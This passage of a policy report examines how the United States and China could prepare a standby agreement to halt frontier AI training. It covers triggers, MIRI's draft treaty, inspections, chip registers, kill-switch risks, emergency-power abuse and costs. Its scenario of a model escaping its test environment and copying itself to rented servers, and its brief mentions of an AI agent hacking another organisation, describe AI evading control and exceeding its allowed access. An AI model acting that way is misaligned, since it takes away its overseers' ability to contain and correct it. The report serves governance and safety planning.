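Automatic triggers were fast only when they used a number that everyone could see and nobody could dispute. The S&P 500 meets that test, but the IEA's 7% threshold didn't, and the agency's founders also set it too high for the crises that came. For AI, the amount of compute used in a training run could serve as an automatic trigger if the chips or the data centre measured it reliably. Somebody will have to judge how dangerous a model is, because experts will disagree about what a test result means. The oil and health records suggest that people hesitate most when a danger grows gradually, which is worrying because AI capabilities may well grow that way.

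Shared data helped most when they didn't come from the party with something to hide. Seismometers in one country can detect an explosion in another, while WHO often has to wait for the affected government to report an outbreak. The IEA's system relies on monthly statistics from its members, according to the agency's slides, but they have more reason to report because they want the oil when supplies run short. AI inspectors would be closer to WHO's position unless they had their own meters and access to the data centres.

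Rehearsals are less useful than they seem. The IEA has run regular exercises since 2002, including one by email to test whether national officials can respond and supply data, yet it took 18 weeks to act over Libya. Exercises can reveal a wrong phone number or a broken switch, but they can't make governments agree that there is an emergency. Permanent staff seem to matter more to whether a system survives. The CTBTO's employees repaired or maintained more than 130 stations in 2025, whereas the rationing coupons sat in a warehouse until the government shredded them.

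Agreeing on shares in advance also helped. In 2026 each IEA member could work out its contribution from a formula, and within days the agency published a list of contributions, from 172 million barrels for the United States to 0.1 million for Luxembourg. A plan for an AI halt could name the sites that each country must shut down before a crisis gives anyone a reason to bargain over them.

### Where the comparison fails

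None of these systems has ever stopped a large, profitable industry for an unknown time, as an AI halt would. Releasing oil reserves adds a valuable product to the market. The four trading pauses of March 2020 lasted an hour in total. A ban on nuclear tests costs companies almost nothing because nuclear explosions are not a commercial product.

Competition makes an AI halt even harder. When a market-wide circuit breaker trips, trading stops on every US exchange at once, so no trader gains an advantage. A country that releases too little oil in an emergency saves some money at its allies' expense, but continuing to train AI during a halt might give a country a lasting military or commercial advantage.

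It is also unclear how a halt would end. A trading pause ends after a set time. Under the IEA's original system, staff recalculated the shortage every month, and the emergency measures lapsed once it was over unless the board voted to keep them. Nobody has a comparable measure for when AI development is safe to resume. Regular expiry dates don't guarantee an end, because they can be renewed repeatedly. Under WHO's rules, the polio emergency that began in May 2014 was still in force at the end of 2025, after dozens of three-month renewals.

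The emergency systems most like a halt are those that impose burdens people would rather avoid, and they have the worst records. WHO has often declared emergencies late, and the US never rationed petrol. A government could partly avoid this problem by making the first stage of a halt short and automatic. A site would stop training for 72 hours if a monitored run passed the compute limit or a serious safety alert remained unexplained. At 86 cents per chip-hour, this would waste about $6 million of hardware time at a site with 100,000 H100s. Officials could use that time to examine the evidence before deciding whether to order a longer halt.

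## An international agreement negotiated in advance

Under a standby agreement, two or more states would settle the terms of a halt before any of them wants one. They would train inspectors and begin exchanging data now. The obligation to stop training frontier AI would take effect only after an agreed trigger, such as a serious accident.

Negotiating early matters because a crisis may leave no time for talks. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of on-and-off talks to reach the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons. A country could halt alone in the meantime, but it wouldn't gain much. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a lone American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China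 might gain a couple of years.

### The obligations in MIRI's draft

Their paper, written at MIRI, contains the fullest draft of what states might have to do in a halt, which could last for decades. All 15 articles would apply from the day the agreement entered into force, so it is not a standby agreement. But most of the obligations would work just as well if they began later.

The United States and China would initially form an Executive Council that would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. A run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.

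The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about three times the 10²⁴ limit, and a site with 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach that limit in under three hours. Few governments would accept such strict limits today, which is the main reason to leave the ban dormant. The table shows one way to divide the draft.

| Subject | In force from the start | Dormant until the trigger |
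|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Executive Council, technical body, Director-General | |
| Chips | A register of clusters, updated every 90 days; 14 days' notice of transfers; records of new production | Moving small clusters into declared sites; limits on production |
| Training | Advance notice of the largest runs | The bans above 10²⁴ and 10²³ operations |
| Checks | Resident inspectors, meters at the largest sites, practice visits | Continuous monitoring of every declared site; switching off chips that inspectors can't check |
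| Research | Agreed definitions of restricted research | The restrictions themselves |
| Disputes | Deadlines for answering questions | Penalties for breaking the halt |

States need to compile the register before a halt is triggered, because the draft gives them 120 days to list and consolidate their clusters. A government that discovered a dangerous model would not want to wait four months to learn where its rival's chips were.

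A simple way to activate the ban would be to set the training limit so high at first that nobody reaches it, then lower it in an emergency. The draft already has most of the provisions this requires. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can change the limit immediately for 30 days, after which both the United States and China must approve the change. But each country also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and the draft doesn't make clear whether it could use that veto during the 30 days. A standby agreement should rule this out, because otherwise either country could block an emergency change within an hour.

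### Who could trigger a halt

A halt could start automatically if measured compute use exceeds the limit. For an accident or a worrying test result, the agreement must specify who decides whether to halt.

Suppose each government has a 50% chance of wanting a halt in a real emergency and a 5% chance each year of calling one needlessly. If their decisions are independent, the choice of rule has large effects.

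| Who must agree | Chance that a halt starts in a real emergency | Chance of a needless halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two states | 75% | 9.75% |
| Both of two states | 25% | 0.25% |
| Three of five states | 50% | 0.1% |

The group of five does better on both counts than two states that must agree. But it could outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that on a matter of national security. The decisions also wouldn't really be independent, because both governments would see some of the same evidence, and a country that was behind might call a halt just to catch up.

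A reasonable compromise is to let either country start a 72-hour stop, at most twice a year, and require both to agree to anything longer. If a country used both of its stops in bad faith, both countries would lose six days of training, or 1.6% of the year. That loss is small enough to accept in exchange for being able to act before the two governments agree on what has happened.

### Checks, length and exit

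During those 72 hours, each side needs evidence that the other has stopped. The draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites and requires operators to switch off any chips that the technical body can't adequately check. Switching them off is a sensible default for a short stop because there is no time to argue about ambiguous readings.

The draft is weaker on hidden sites. Either government can request a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. A standby agreement should copy that rule. With only two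 council members, neither could then block an inspection alone.

The inspectors also need to be in the country already. A flight from Washington to Beijing takes about 14 hours, and the draft suggests that a site might be up to 12 hours from an international airport. Together those exceed the 24-hour deadline.

After 72 hours the two governments could extend the stop to 30 days, and then renew it for fixed periods. The important choice is whether a halt lapses unless both renew it, which lets either government end it by doing nothing, or continues until both lift it, which lets either hold the other to it indefinitely. In the draft, emergency changes lapse after 30 days, while the permanent limits stay until the council changes them. States would be much more likely to sign a standby agreement in which every halt lapses unless renewed. The renewal dates should match domestic law, since a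 president can't promise a year-long halt if Congress has to approve anything beyond 90 days.

The two governments should also agree on what would justify restarting. MIRI's draft agreement is meant to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A halt that follows one accident could have a narrower test, such as engineers finding the cause and both governments seeing the repaired safeguards work.

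Withdrawal terms are harder to set. The draft has no end date, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its covered clusters. Even then, other members could sabotage or attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. Few governments would sign a standby agreement on those terms. A workable version could let members withdraw on a few months' notice while the halt is dormant, but impose a longer delay on any notice given during a halt.

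A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can sign a political agreement without a Senate vote, but the next president could drop the agreement as easily as Reagan dropped petrol rationing.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

The United States and China have agreed on something much smaller, a line for warning each other about AI accidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. President Trump didn't sound eager for more. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that, before meeting President Xi that week, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

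After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and a November dialogue in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

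On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing models before release and direct alerts about serious incidents. It came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

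Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both accounts of the conversation are American, and neither describes any result from the dialogue between officials. A rule about military decisions also wouldn't stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

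A warning line, unlike a commitment to halt, doesn't require the recipient of a warning to do anything. If Washington reported an accident, a Chinese developer could keep training, and might even speed up on learning that a rival was in trouble. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to freeze their numbers of missile launchers until 1972. A line also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

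The channel is still worth finishing, and older agreements offer a model. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to create dedicated centres for exchanging notifications. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, where they could name the two duty offices, define what counts as an incident and schedule a monthly test call, all without committing either country to a halt.

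A larger agreement between the US and China looks far off. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The US had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. The US may also have less to offer than it hoped, since Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can legally buy.

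### From an alert to a mutual halt

Suppose an American developer discovers that a model in training has escaped its test environment and copied itself to rented servers in three countries. Chinese companies are training models by a similar method. Both governments have signed a standby agreement that lets either call a 72-hour stop.

| Hour | What happens under the agreement | What exists in early December 2026 |
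|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer stops its run and tells the US government | Partly in place: some states require incident reports, but allow much longer |
| 1 | A US duty officer checks the event against the agreed definition and alerts Beijing | A channel announced in September; as of 17 November, no public definition or named staff |
| 2 | A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the alert and wakes the technical team | No reply procedure made public as of 17 November |
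| 3 | Washington calls the 72-hour stop and orders every American developer to halt | Nothing: no agreement, and no US statute that expressly allows the order |
| 4 | Beijing orders Chinese developers to halt | Nothing that obliges it to, though it could probably stop private companies |
| 5 | Operators in both countries have stopped the covered runs | Some companies' own systems, but no joint procedure |
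| 8 | The governments exchange lists of stopped sites and compare them with the register | Nothing: no shared register |
| 24 | Resident inspectors have reached the ten largest sites in each country | Nothing: no inspectors with a right to enter |
| 30 | A Chinese site is using too much power; its operator shows that the extra load is a permitted customer service | Nothing: no shared meters or deadline for an answer |
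| 48 | Engineers compare notes on how the model escaped, without exchanging weights | Partly in place: the dialogue is meant to cover testing methods |
| 66 | The two presidents discuss an extension | They can call each other, but have no terms to extend |
| 72 | The stop becomes a 30-day halt, or lapses | Nothing |

Even on this fast timetable, one Chinese cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations in the five hours before it stopped, almost twice MIRI's limit for an entire run. The dispute procedure in MIRI's draft would be far too slow here, because it gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. In five days, the same cluster could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

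Beijing's decision at hour 4 is the most likely point of failure. Chinese officials might suspect that the American company, having already lost its training run, is tricking its rivals into losing three days as well. Washington should therefore stop its whole industry first. It could also send Beijing the addresses of the servers where the model is running, so that Chinese investigators could check for themselves.

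The halt would give engineers time to learn what went wrong before somebody else trained a similar model. It wouldn't remove the escaped copies, which cloud companies would have to find and shut down separately.

### Old limits, disputed alarms and hoarded chips

A dormant agreement can go out of date before anyone uses it. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The draft's review conferences are three years apart, and in that time a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² to stay equally strict. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, the limit would have to drop to 10²¹, which 16 H100s could reach in under a day.

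The technical body could deal with much of this by updating the numbers every six months, without reopening the treaty. It should test each new limit in a practice activation. Even so, a standby agreement is most useful in its first few years, before a few untracked servers are enough to train a dangerous model.

Governments will also disagree about whether an incident was serious. The 72-hour stop avoids that argument at first, but a longer halt requires both sides to accept the evidence, most of which may be on one company's servers. The agreement could require companies to preserve their logs and could list specific qualifying events, such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's control or hacking another organisation without instructions. Negotiators should test the list on real cases before they sign. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would presumably qualify.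 The one that contacted an outside chatbot in September is less clear, and if the two governments can't agree about it during negotiations, they should rewrite the definition.

Chip hoarding is the most serious objection, because the negotiations could cause it. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and the total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, manufacturers will add almost 18 million in the following 120 days. A state could divert 100,000 of those and leave them out of its first declaration.

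The best defence is to make the register cover every advanced chip sold since a date well before the talks began. A government would then have to declare any chips it bought quietly during the negotiations, and inspectors could compare its declaration with the makers' sales records. MIRI's draft also allows the council to cap yearly chip production so that nobody can stockpile chips. Neither measure would reliably catch chips that China makes and sells at home, unless inspectors can enter Chinese factories. American negotiators should therefore make factory access one of their first requests, and they would have to offer the same access in the United States.

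## Preventing surveillance, abuse and concentration of power

Chip registers, resident inspectors and shutdown powers would be in place even in years when nobody needs a halt. Officials could use them to pry into companies' work, punish a company they dislike or hold back every AI project except their own. A foreign government or a hacker might also get hold of the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a warning from Sastry and colleagues that governments could use control over compute to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

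### What monitoring could expose

Checking what chips are doing can reveal much more private information than a list of their owners, which reveals little about ordinary people. If inspectors rerun a sample of a chatbot's requests to confirm that a site isn't training a model, they may read medical questions, legal advice or a company's unreleased source code. They may also learn how a developer trains its models, which would be very valuable to a rival.

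Records can be sensitive even if they leave out the content. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip exported. These records would help investigators find smuggled chips, but they would also help a thief or a hostile army. Some proposals would monitor people as well as machines. Barnett and colleagues list measures that include tracking the location of important researchers and monitoring their computers.

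### Selective orders and exempt projects

An official with the power to stop dangerous models can use it selectively. If three companies' models fail the same test, an order against only one of them sends its customers to the other two. The threat of an order may be enough to deter a company from criticising the government.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why companies might worry. When the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability, according to Rozenshtein. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. A federal judge found the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The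 World's Most Powerful*. This doesn't prove that the June order was political. The department gave a security reason, and the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit a new model too.

A government could also exempt itself. If it stopped every company from training models while its military laboratory continued, it would end the halt with the most advanced models in the country. Nuclear inspections set a discouraging precedent, since the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which of their sites to open to international inspectors.

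### China, Nvidia and the argument over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. TRT World (2025) reported that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The regulator didn't name the experts or identify a flaw, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons usually isn't a penalty under Chinese law.

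The accusation may have been a bargaining move, but American conduct made it easier to believe. That August, two people with direct knowledge said US authorities had hidden trackers in some chip shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers were meant to catch smugglers and weren't part of the chips themselves, but that might not reassure a Chinese buyer.

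Nvidia also faced pressure from American lawmakers who wanted its chips tracked. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and undermine trust in American technology. Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so someone who stole control of a switch could disrupt those too. The company compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the encrypted messages.

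Clipper is weaker evidence than Nvidia suggests. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade government access rather than letting outsiders in. Wiretapping systems are a better example. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the lawful-interception software in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, US officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

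If someone stole the keys to a worldwide chip switch and turned off 20 million H100-equivalents for a day, the idle hardware alone would cost about

20 million × $0.86 × 24 ≈ $410 million,

and the interrupted services would presumably cost far more. The thief could instead approve chips that a halt was supposed to stop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares two designs for the controls. A single guard processor in a sealed box is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Thousands of tiny locks spread across the chip avoid that, but they are physically more exposed. Neither design helps if one organisation holds the master key and loses it.

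Nvidia's objection applies much less to location checks, which don't have to be able to turn anything off.

### Plan A and its critics

A sharp recent argument about these powers concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Semafor, the plan proposes that the US and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. AI chips would eventually contain software that lets either country halt them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

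*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A would put each country's economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. The plan relies on mutual deterrence, since a country that disables its rival's chips can expect to lose its own. But the US economy may depend more on AI chips than China's does, so China might gain if both countries lost their chips. Experts would also probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The critique also finds almost no procedure for settling disputes before one country disables the other's chips. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still be a significant improvement on the status quo.

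A remote switch for another country's chips would be a new weapon, which is a good reason not to give one to any country. Each government could instead shut down the chips on its own territory while foreign inspectors watch, though this would be slower and a government could refuse.

Séb Krier, another critic, describes a system in which a "cadre of elites" decides which research to permit and caps the world's compute. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* responds that the plan's deal creates no global central planner and would significantly reduce AI companies' profits. Plan A also calls for companies to publish their research, so that more countries and firms can build comparable models. But a government could adopt the controls without the openness. A commenter on the LessWrong critique argues that any such plan has a close variant that gives more power to those carrying it out, who would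 rationally choose that variant.

Astral Codex Ten concedes that risk but denies that Plan A would create a surveillance state. The blog compares the plan's chip rules to American controls on drugs like Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most people barely notice. It also notes that AI companies already monitor conversations. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user's violent posts to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada.

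The drug comparison is fair for registering chips, but not for inspecting what they compute, because a Xanax factory doesn't store its customers' private conversations. Plan A calls for AI companies to delete users' conversations, and if that rule held, users might have more privacy than they do now. But the plan would also end the training of new open-weight models, which people can run on computers they control. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this would be a real loss of freedom.

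### Emergency powers that outlasted their emergencies

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that the country had been under a declared national emergency since 1933. Congress responded in 1976 by passing a law that ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

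Export controls, which a halt might rely on, have a similar history. The law authorizing them lapsed in 2001, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep them in force. That emergency remained their main legal basis until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

Governments also find new uses for emergency powers. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, French police used anti-terrorism powers to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit. In the United States, Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let investigators demand business records in terrorism cases. The public learned in 2013 that officials had secretly used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls.

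Powers that last are easier to remember than those that end on time, so these cases don't show how often powers persist. Congress did end the COVID-19 national emergency in 2023, with President Biden's agreement, and Section 215 lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. Expiry dates seem to work better when the legislature must vote to continue a power than when the president can renew it alone.

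### Safeguards and what they cost

| Harm | Safeguard | Cost in speed or certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed customer data and trade secrets | Collect totals, not content | Officials often can't tell training from inference |
| Trackers that become kill switches | Keep location checks separate from shutdown control | Somebody on site has to stop the machines |
| A biased official or a stolen key | Require two or more bodies to approve an order | Delay while they confer |
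| Powers that never end | Expiry dates | A halt may lapse while the danger remains |
| Selective orders | Early court review | A judge may lift a justified order |
| Secret orders | A published log | Publication may reveal a weakness to attackers |
| Exempt government projects | The same rules for public and private sites | Inspectors may learn military secrets |

**Totals.** Cloud companies can count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near a legal threshold, without looking at data or code, as Ansari explains. On H100s at full speed, a limit of 10²⁵ operations comes to

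10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours.

A business that runs a chatbot on 4,000 H100s uses about 2.9 million chip-hours in 30 days, so it would set off the warning without training anything.

Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. If it is equally accurate on other work, and 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, it would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Most follow-up checks would then intrude on customers who aren't training AI. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

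The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by saying that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text that Huizenga offered is weaker, because it says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require one, and it leaves the Secretary's other export powers intact. It is still an improvement on the May 2025 version, which, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

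Keeping tracking firmly separate from shutdown would require an outright ban on adding shutdown functions to the tracking system, and independent checks of software updates, since an update could add one later. If a government wants renewable operating permits as a backup, a different agency should hold the keys for those permits.

**Shared authority.** Suppose officials can reach each approver within ten minutes 90% of the time, and a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing each approver's key. If these events are independent, requiring any two of three approvers works well, because officials can reach at least two within ten minutes about 97% of the time, and the chance of a thief stealing at least two keys in a year is about 0.12%.

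| Who must approve | Chance of approval within ten minutes | Yearly chance that a thief can issue an order |
|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 90% | 2% |
| Two named approvers | 81% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.12% |

These figures assume that everyone who can be reached agrees. Two cabinet secretaries who answer to the same president provide little protection against political abuse, so one approval should come from outside the executive, perhaps from a judge on call. Officials could act alone for the first 72 hours if the judge can't be reached.

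**Expiry dates.** Detailed workload records and orders should both have expiry dates. However, deleting the records would make it harder to investigate an old training run.

Courts are a weak check when they hear only one side. The US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though the government often revised weak applications before the court ruled. In a dispute over a halt, the company should get a chance to respond to the evidence within days. If officials stop one developer, they should also have to explain why they did not act against similar models.

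**Published logs.** The June 2026 order reached Anthropic in what Harvard Law Review calls a "secret letter issued without warning". The Cato Institute (2026) argued that the order failed to respect the rule of law, which requires, among other things, that the people affected know the rules. A public log could list each order's time, target and legal basis immediately, and omit technical details until engineers have fixed the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes giving civil-society groups access to audit logs and the right to challenge decisions before an independent body.

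**Government projects.** Domestic inspectors with security clearance could apply the same rules at classified sites. During a full shutdown, sealed electricity meters could give a rival state some assurance without revealing what the chips had been used for. The meters are less useful if the site keeps running permitted models. If a government refuses even the meters, other countries will probably assume that it has exempted some of its projects from the halt.

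### Whether waiting would bring harsher controls

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after companies have deployed it "will require much more invasive measures", if it is possible at all.

Technical evidence gives this some support. As algorithms improve, officials have to watch smaller clusters and therefore more owners. Privacy-protecting tools also take time to build. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Barnett expects that states may demand full visibility of what every chip is running if they don't trust the available monitoring.

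The Patriot Act offers mixed evidence on whether planning a halt in advance would limit abuse. It became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, which suggests that frightened legislatures pass broad powers quickly. But the Justice Department had asked for many of those powers before the attacks. A plan for halting AI could likewise give officials a list of powers to request in a crisis, and monitoring equipment already in place would be easier to expand.

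Early controls can also be harsh. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could use financial records and interview data-centre technicians to find undeclared clusters under MIRI's draft treaty. There is a good case for starting early on chip sales records and on research into monitoring that protects privacy, but a poor one for tracking researchers now, because that would impose one of the harshest measures in order to avoid harsh measures later.

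## What halt readiness costs, and who pays

Halt readiness costs money even if nobody ever orders a halt. Governments have to pay inspectors and maintain a chip registry, and companies have to change their products and file reports. Stopping the AI industry would cost far more, but those costs begin only if a halt happens. Until then, the possibility of a halt adds costs only if it makes investors more cautious.

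Barnett says his recommended preparations would impose "relatively small costs today", but he puts no figure on them. The budgets of similar agencies give realistic prices for inspectors, engineers and equipment, though estimates of how many of each a halt system would need are mostly guesswork.

### A budget for the US government

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has €171.4 million for verification in 2026, according to IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). That is about $200 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, NEI Magazine reports, so each day costs about

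$200 million ÷ 14,000 ≈ $14,300.

This price includes the laboratories and analysts that support each visit. It leaves out voluntary contributions from member states, so the true cost is somewhat higher.

CTBTO's *The Organization* lists the test-ban organisation's 2026 budget as $139.31 million, or about $410,000 for each of its 340 staff. According to CTBTO figures, the organisation had also budgeted $557.57 million by the end of 2025 to install and upgrade monitoring stations, or roughly $1.9 million for each station installed.

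The US export-control bureau, BIS, received $235 million for fiscal 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The request includes nearly $152 million for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support staff (Roll Call 2026, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*), or about $486,000 per person. The bureau's head told Congress that it also wants $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), or about $308,000 per person. A separate bill would authorise $25 million a year to modernise the bureau's computer systems (Congressional Budget Office 2026).

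The table applies these prices to a yearly budget for the United States over the first five years.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Guesses behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry staff | $15m | $31m | $92m | 50, 100 or 300 people, at the price of a BIS engineer |
| Inspectors | $49m | $146m | $522m | Low: 100 who travel between sites. Middle: those 100, plus 200 who keep one inspector on duty each day at the 100 largest sites. High: daily inspection of the 100 largest sites at the IAEA's price |
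| Monitoring research | $31m | $122m | $398m | 100, 300 or 1,000 engineers, with none, 1,000 or 3,000 test chips a year at $30,000 each |
| Equipment | $25m | $62m | $210m | Registry software, plus meters and sensors at none, 100 or 500 sites, at the price of a test-ban station |
| Rehearsals | $9m | $23m | $78m | One field exercise a year at the cost of the one in Namibia, plus compensation for none, 80 or 400 two-hour drills |
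| Diplomacy | $15m | $36m | $85m | 50 officials, plus half the cost of no joint body, one with 100 staff, or one as large as the test-ban organisation |
| **Total** | **$144m** | **$420m** | **$1,385m** | |

The research estimate is the least certain, because nobody knows how much work it will take to build monitors that can withstand a hostile state. The middle estimate for the total is close to the $414.2 million that a Senate bill would give BIS for all its work in fiscal 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Nvidia takes in that much revenue in about eight hours. Ten years at the high estimate would cost about $14 billion, which is less than the $20 billion in the earlier example of when to start, though the $20 billion also had to cover misuse of the new powers. China and other countries would need their own budgets. If their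 combined spending matched that of the United States, the middle estimate for the world would be $840 million a year.

Official estimates for chip-tracking bills are much lower. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would require the equivalent of 10 more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. But the act covers only exports and leaves most of the tracking to companies, so that money would pay for only a small part of a halt system.

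Hiring may be harder than finding the money. The middle budget requires 750 people, including researchers. BIS had funding for 585 posts in 2024, only 182 more than in 2013, and GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. According to the Congressional Budget Office, one bill would let the bureau recruit at most 25 technical experts outside the normal civil-service process and pay them at senior rates.

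### Fines, fees and unpaid dues

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, but a single settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials came to $252 million. Income from fines therefore depends heavily on a few large cases, and it should shrink if companies start obeying the rules. BIS can also spend only part of the money without further approval from Congress. An inspectorate that relied on fines for funding would have a reason to go looking for violations, which is a bad incentive for an agency with power over private data centres.

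A small fee on AI chips would be steadier. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year, so the middle budget could come from a fee of

$420 million ÷ $430 billion ≈ 0.1%,

or about $30 on a $30,000 chip. Buyers would probably end up paying most of it. That seems fair, since the companies buying the most chips are the ones that inspectors would spend the most time watching.

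Any joint body with China could run into the same funding problems as the IAEA. The IAEA's members have frozen its budget for 2026 and 2027, which amounts to a cut of 3.8% a year after inflation, as G-77 and China (2026) complained. The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of that budget and have increasingly paid late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Unpaid contributions reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*). The same two governments would pay for most of a halt inspectorate, so they should deposit at least a year's funding in advance to prevent either from weakening the inspections by withholding its share.

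### What chipmakers would pay

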